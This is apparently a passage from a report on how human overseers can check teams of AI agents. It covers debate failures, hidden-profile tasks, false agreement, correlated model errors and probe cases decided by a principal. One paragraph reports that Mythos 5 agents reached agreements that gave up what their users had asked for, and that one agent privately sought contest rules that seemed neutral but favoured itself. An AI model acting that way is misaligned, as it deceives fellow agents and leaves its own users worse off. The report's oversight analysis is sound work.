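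Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 successful ones and found two errors that were much more common in the failures. *Premature consensus*, where agents agree before checking the evidence, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. *Persistent wrong framing*, where the group keeps a mistaken view of the question after someone has corrected it, appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Ordinary reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. These comparisons exclude the coding tasks and adjust for the mix of subjects.

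The gap in premature consensus between failed and successful debates is probably exaggerated. The labels for failed debates came from a process that looked for reasons they had failed, while a model that didn't know the outcome labelled the successful ones. When a model labelled another 304 debates without knowing any of the outcomes, it found premature consensus about equally often in debates that reached right and wrong answers. Quick agreement is therefore a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

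Pitre and colleagues used those 304 debates to build an early-warning model. After each round, it predicts whether premature consensus will begin in the next one, using only the pattern of answers and the agents' stated confidence. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. Overall, it classified 66% of debates correctly, a modest gain over the 56% achieved by a rule that never gives a warning. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, since two rounds of labelling by the same method agreed with a kappa of only 0.62.

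Some evidence also favours discussion. Simple misreadings of a question were among the easier errors for the groups to correct, but the groups struggled once a wrong framing had become their shared starting point.

#### Facts that only one agent has

Discussion can also fail because agents don't give enough weight to what only one of them knows. Suppose all three support agents can see the ticket count, but only B has read an email in which the head of support complains about tickets closed too early. That email should decide the matter, but the discussion may focus on the count because all three agents can bring it up.

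In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests in which four copies of a Claude model discussed a choice of this kind, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Groups of the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic was testing its own models, though the results are not favourable to them.

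Human groups have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, tested groups of four people and groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. Discussion raised the agents' accuracy from 1% to 20%, while the people stayed below 20% before and after. A single agent with every fact reached 43%, and four agents that each had every fact reached 69% after discussion. Changing the tone of the prompts did not easily solve the problem. Cooperative agents tended to seek agreement instead of information, and more argumentative ones had trouble reaching a common decision.

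So it makes sense to give every agent the same facts before discussion starts. In the support case, the overseer would forward the email to A and C.

#### Peace on the wrong terms

Anthropic also created open conflicts by instructing three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the run never ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs.

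An agreement between agents could still leave their users worse off. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result and gave up what their own users had asked for. In its private reasoning, one agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A and B could similarly agree to close tickets after 15 days of silence. They would stop undoing each other's work, but the head of support might not want that rule.

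Agreement can also come from copying, as it did when Gao and Xiao's agents switched measures after reading highly rated reports. A workable rule is to let agents exchange facts freely but send any dispute about what the instruction means to the principal.

### Same words, different readings

After a discussion, all three support agents might agree with the sentence "We close a ticket once the problem is resolved." A could take "resolved" to mean that someone has sent a fix, B that the customer has confirmed it, and C that someone has replied. In false agreement like this, the agents accept the same words or plan but still interpret them differently, so their next actions can conflict just as before.

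Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, offer a way to look for it. They sort cases by whether agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons, and attach a default response to each combination. Applied to the support team, their scheme looks like this:

| | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar reasons** | Two agents leave a ticket open because nobody has confirmed the fix. *Accept.* | Two agents require confirmation, but only one counts "Thanks, I'll try that." *Pass to a person.* |
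| **Different reasons** | A leaves a ticket open because the customer wrote yesterday, B because nobody has confirmed the fix. *Accept, and keep both reasons.* | A closes a silent ticket because it has gone quiet, B leaves it open because nobody has confirmed the fix. *Get more context.* |

High risk or a legal requirement overrides these defaults and sends even a unanimous case to a person.

False agreement falls in the bottom left cell, which Wawer and Chudziak consider reassuring. They had five agents with different outlooks, such as a focus on harm or on free expression, decide whether to keep or remove 600 online posts. The agents reached the same decision for different reasons on 118 posts. Human annotators disagreed least about these posts, with an average disagreement of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for the 24 posts where the agents agreed for similar reasons.

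That finding makes sense for posts, because each one is decided separately. If two agents want to remove a post for different reasons, it still comes down. But an instruction covers hundreds of decisions, and agents will apply their reasons to the next ticket, where different reasons can lead to different actions. So when agents agree for different reasons, the overseer should change one fact and ask again. If the customer in the table had last written ten days ago instead of yesterday, A would close the ticket and B wouldn't.

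The bottom right cell also needs adjusting. "More context" there can mean another round of discussion, but A and B would only be discussing what someone else meant, and they would still lack the head of support's answer.

The scheme is a useful checklist, but the experiment gives it only modest support. All five agents ran on one model, and a program judged the similarity of their reasons from the wording, which is an unreliable guide to meaning. The scheme flagged 85% of the posts that people disagree about, but only 40% of its flags were correct, compared with 33% for random flags.

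### When every agent makes the same mistake

Suppose the agents now agree in substance as well. All three treat "Thanks, I'll try that" as a confirmation, for the same reason, but the head of support does not. Comparing the agents' readings cannot reveal this shared misreading, because it only finds differences between them.

Engineers learned this from human programmers. In the 1970s, some proposed having several programmers write the same program separately, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. The plan relies on the programmers making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions written separately from one specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who edits a newsletter on embedded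 software. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on, and supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the method has become attractive again now that AI can write extra versions cheaply.

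Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models should make fewer mistakes but may have a larger proportion of them in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

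Agents can also make similar choices when there is no right answer. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on the same programming project, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents with different roles and histories should vary more, but three copies of one model reading the same sentence are a weak check on each other.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to reading an instruction. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

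Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, the three support agents would be worth about 1.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the number of votes they were worth, because their errors became more alike. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose, but the models' errors overlapped heavily even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

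#### An exception for contradictions

One kind of shared error can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested for it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which uses "false agreement" for what this report calls a shared misreading. They showed models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. Among the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

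An overseer could ask agents whether a ticket is cleared and, separately, whether its customer still has to confirm the fix. Agents that answer yes to both have contradicted the amended instruction. But agents that wrongly count "Thanks, I'll try that" as confirmation will answer yes and then no. Those answers are consistent, so the test misses a misreading that the agents have settled on.

### How far mixed model families help

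Some evidence suggests that building the team from models by different companies helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel also beat its best single member. In the earlier example, the Claude agents revealed the ambiguity of "volume", which would have stayed hidden in a team of only Codex agents.

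Other results are less encouraging. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each paired models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions.

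Gorbett and colleagues explain why less similar errors may bring little benefit. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose A and B run on the same model, each misreads 10% of tickets, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both misread a ticket 4.2% of the time (0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09). If B moves to another company's model and the correlation falls to 0.26, the rate of shared errors falls to 3.3%. But if the new model misreads 15% of tickets, with the same 0.26 correlation, the rate is 4.3%, slightly higher than before the switch.

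The two correlations in this example are those Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between model families, using probes that read the models' activations. The actual change in shared errors was small and inconsistent. With one type of probe, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The study used only open models, and judging fixed claims is simpler than reading an instruction.

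Correlations between pairs of agents can also make a large team look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that on open-ended problems all the models failed together several times more often than the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed. An instruction like "clear the backlog" is open-ended because it doesn't come with a list of options that might include the right reading.

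A second model family is still worth adding when it costs little and its model is about as capable as the first, but the overseer cannot know how many misreadings the two families still share.

### Cases that need the principal's answer

To find a misreading that every agent shares, the overseer needs an answer that doesn't come from an agent. Suppose the support team has received the amended instruction, and the head of support decides the same four probe cases without seeing the agents' answers:

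| Is the ticket cleared? | A | B | C | Head of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "That fixed it." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer writes "Thanks, I'll try that." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer does not answer the reminder. | No | No | No | No |
| The customer's colleague confirms that it works. | No | No | No | Yes |

The agents agree on all four cases and are wrong about two. One mistake would inflate the number of cleared tickets, and the other would leave solved problems open.

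The principal should decide some cases on which the agents agree, as well as those that divide them, because only the agreed cases can contain a shared misreading. A busy principal will want to skip the agreed cases. In the earlier set of ten made-up tickets, the agents split on four and agreed on six, so the head of support should decide the four and also a few of the six.

Checking a few cases where the agents agree can miss a misreading they share. If the misreading affects one ticket in ten, a random sample of five tickets will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it would take a sample of 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected ticket. It is more efficient to check the cases where a shared mistake would do the most harm, such as those that end with a message to a customer or a number in a report to the board.

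Somebody who knows the customers should write some of the cases, because models that misread an instruction in the same way may also overlook the same situations. An agent that has overlooked the possibility of a colleague's reply, for example, won't suggest it as a test. Other cases can come from last month's tickets. The head of support has already decided these, so the overseer only has to remove the outcomes before showing them to the agents.
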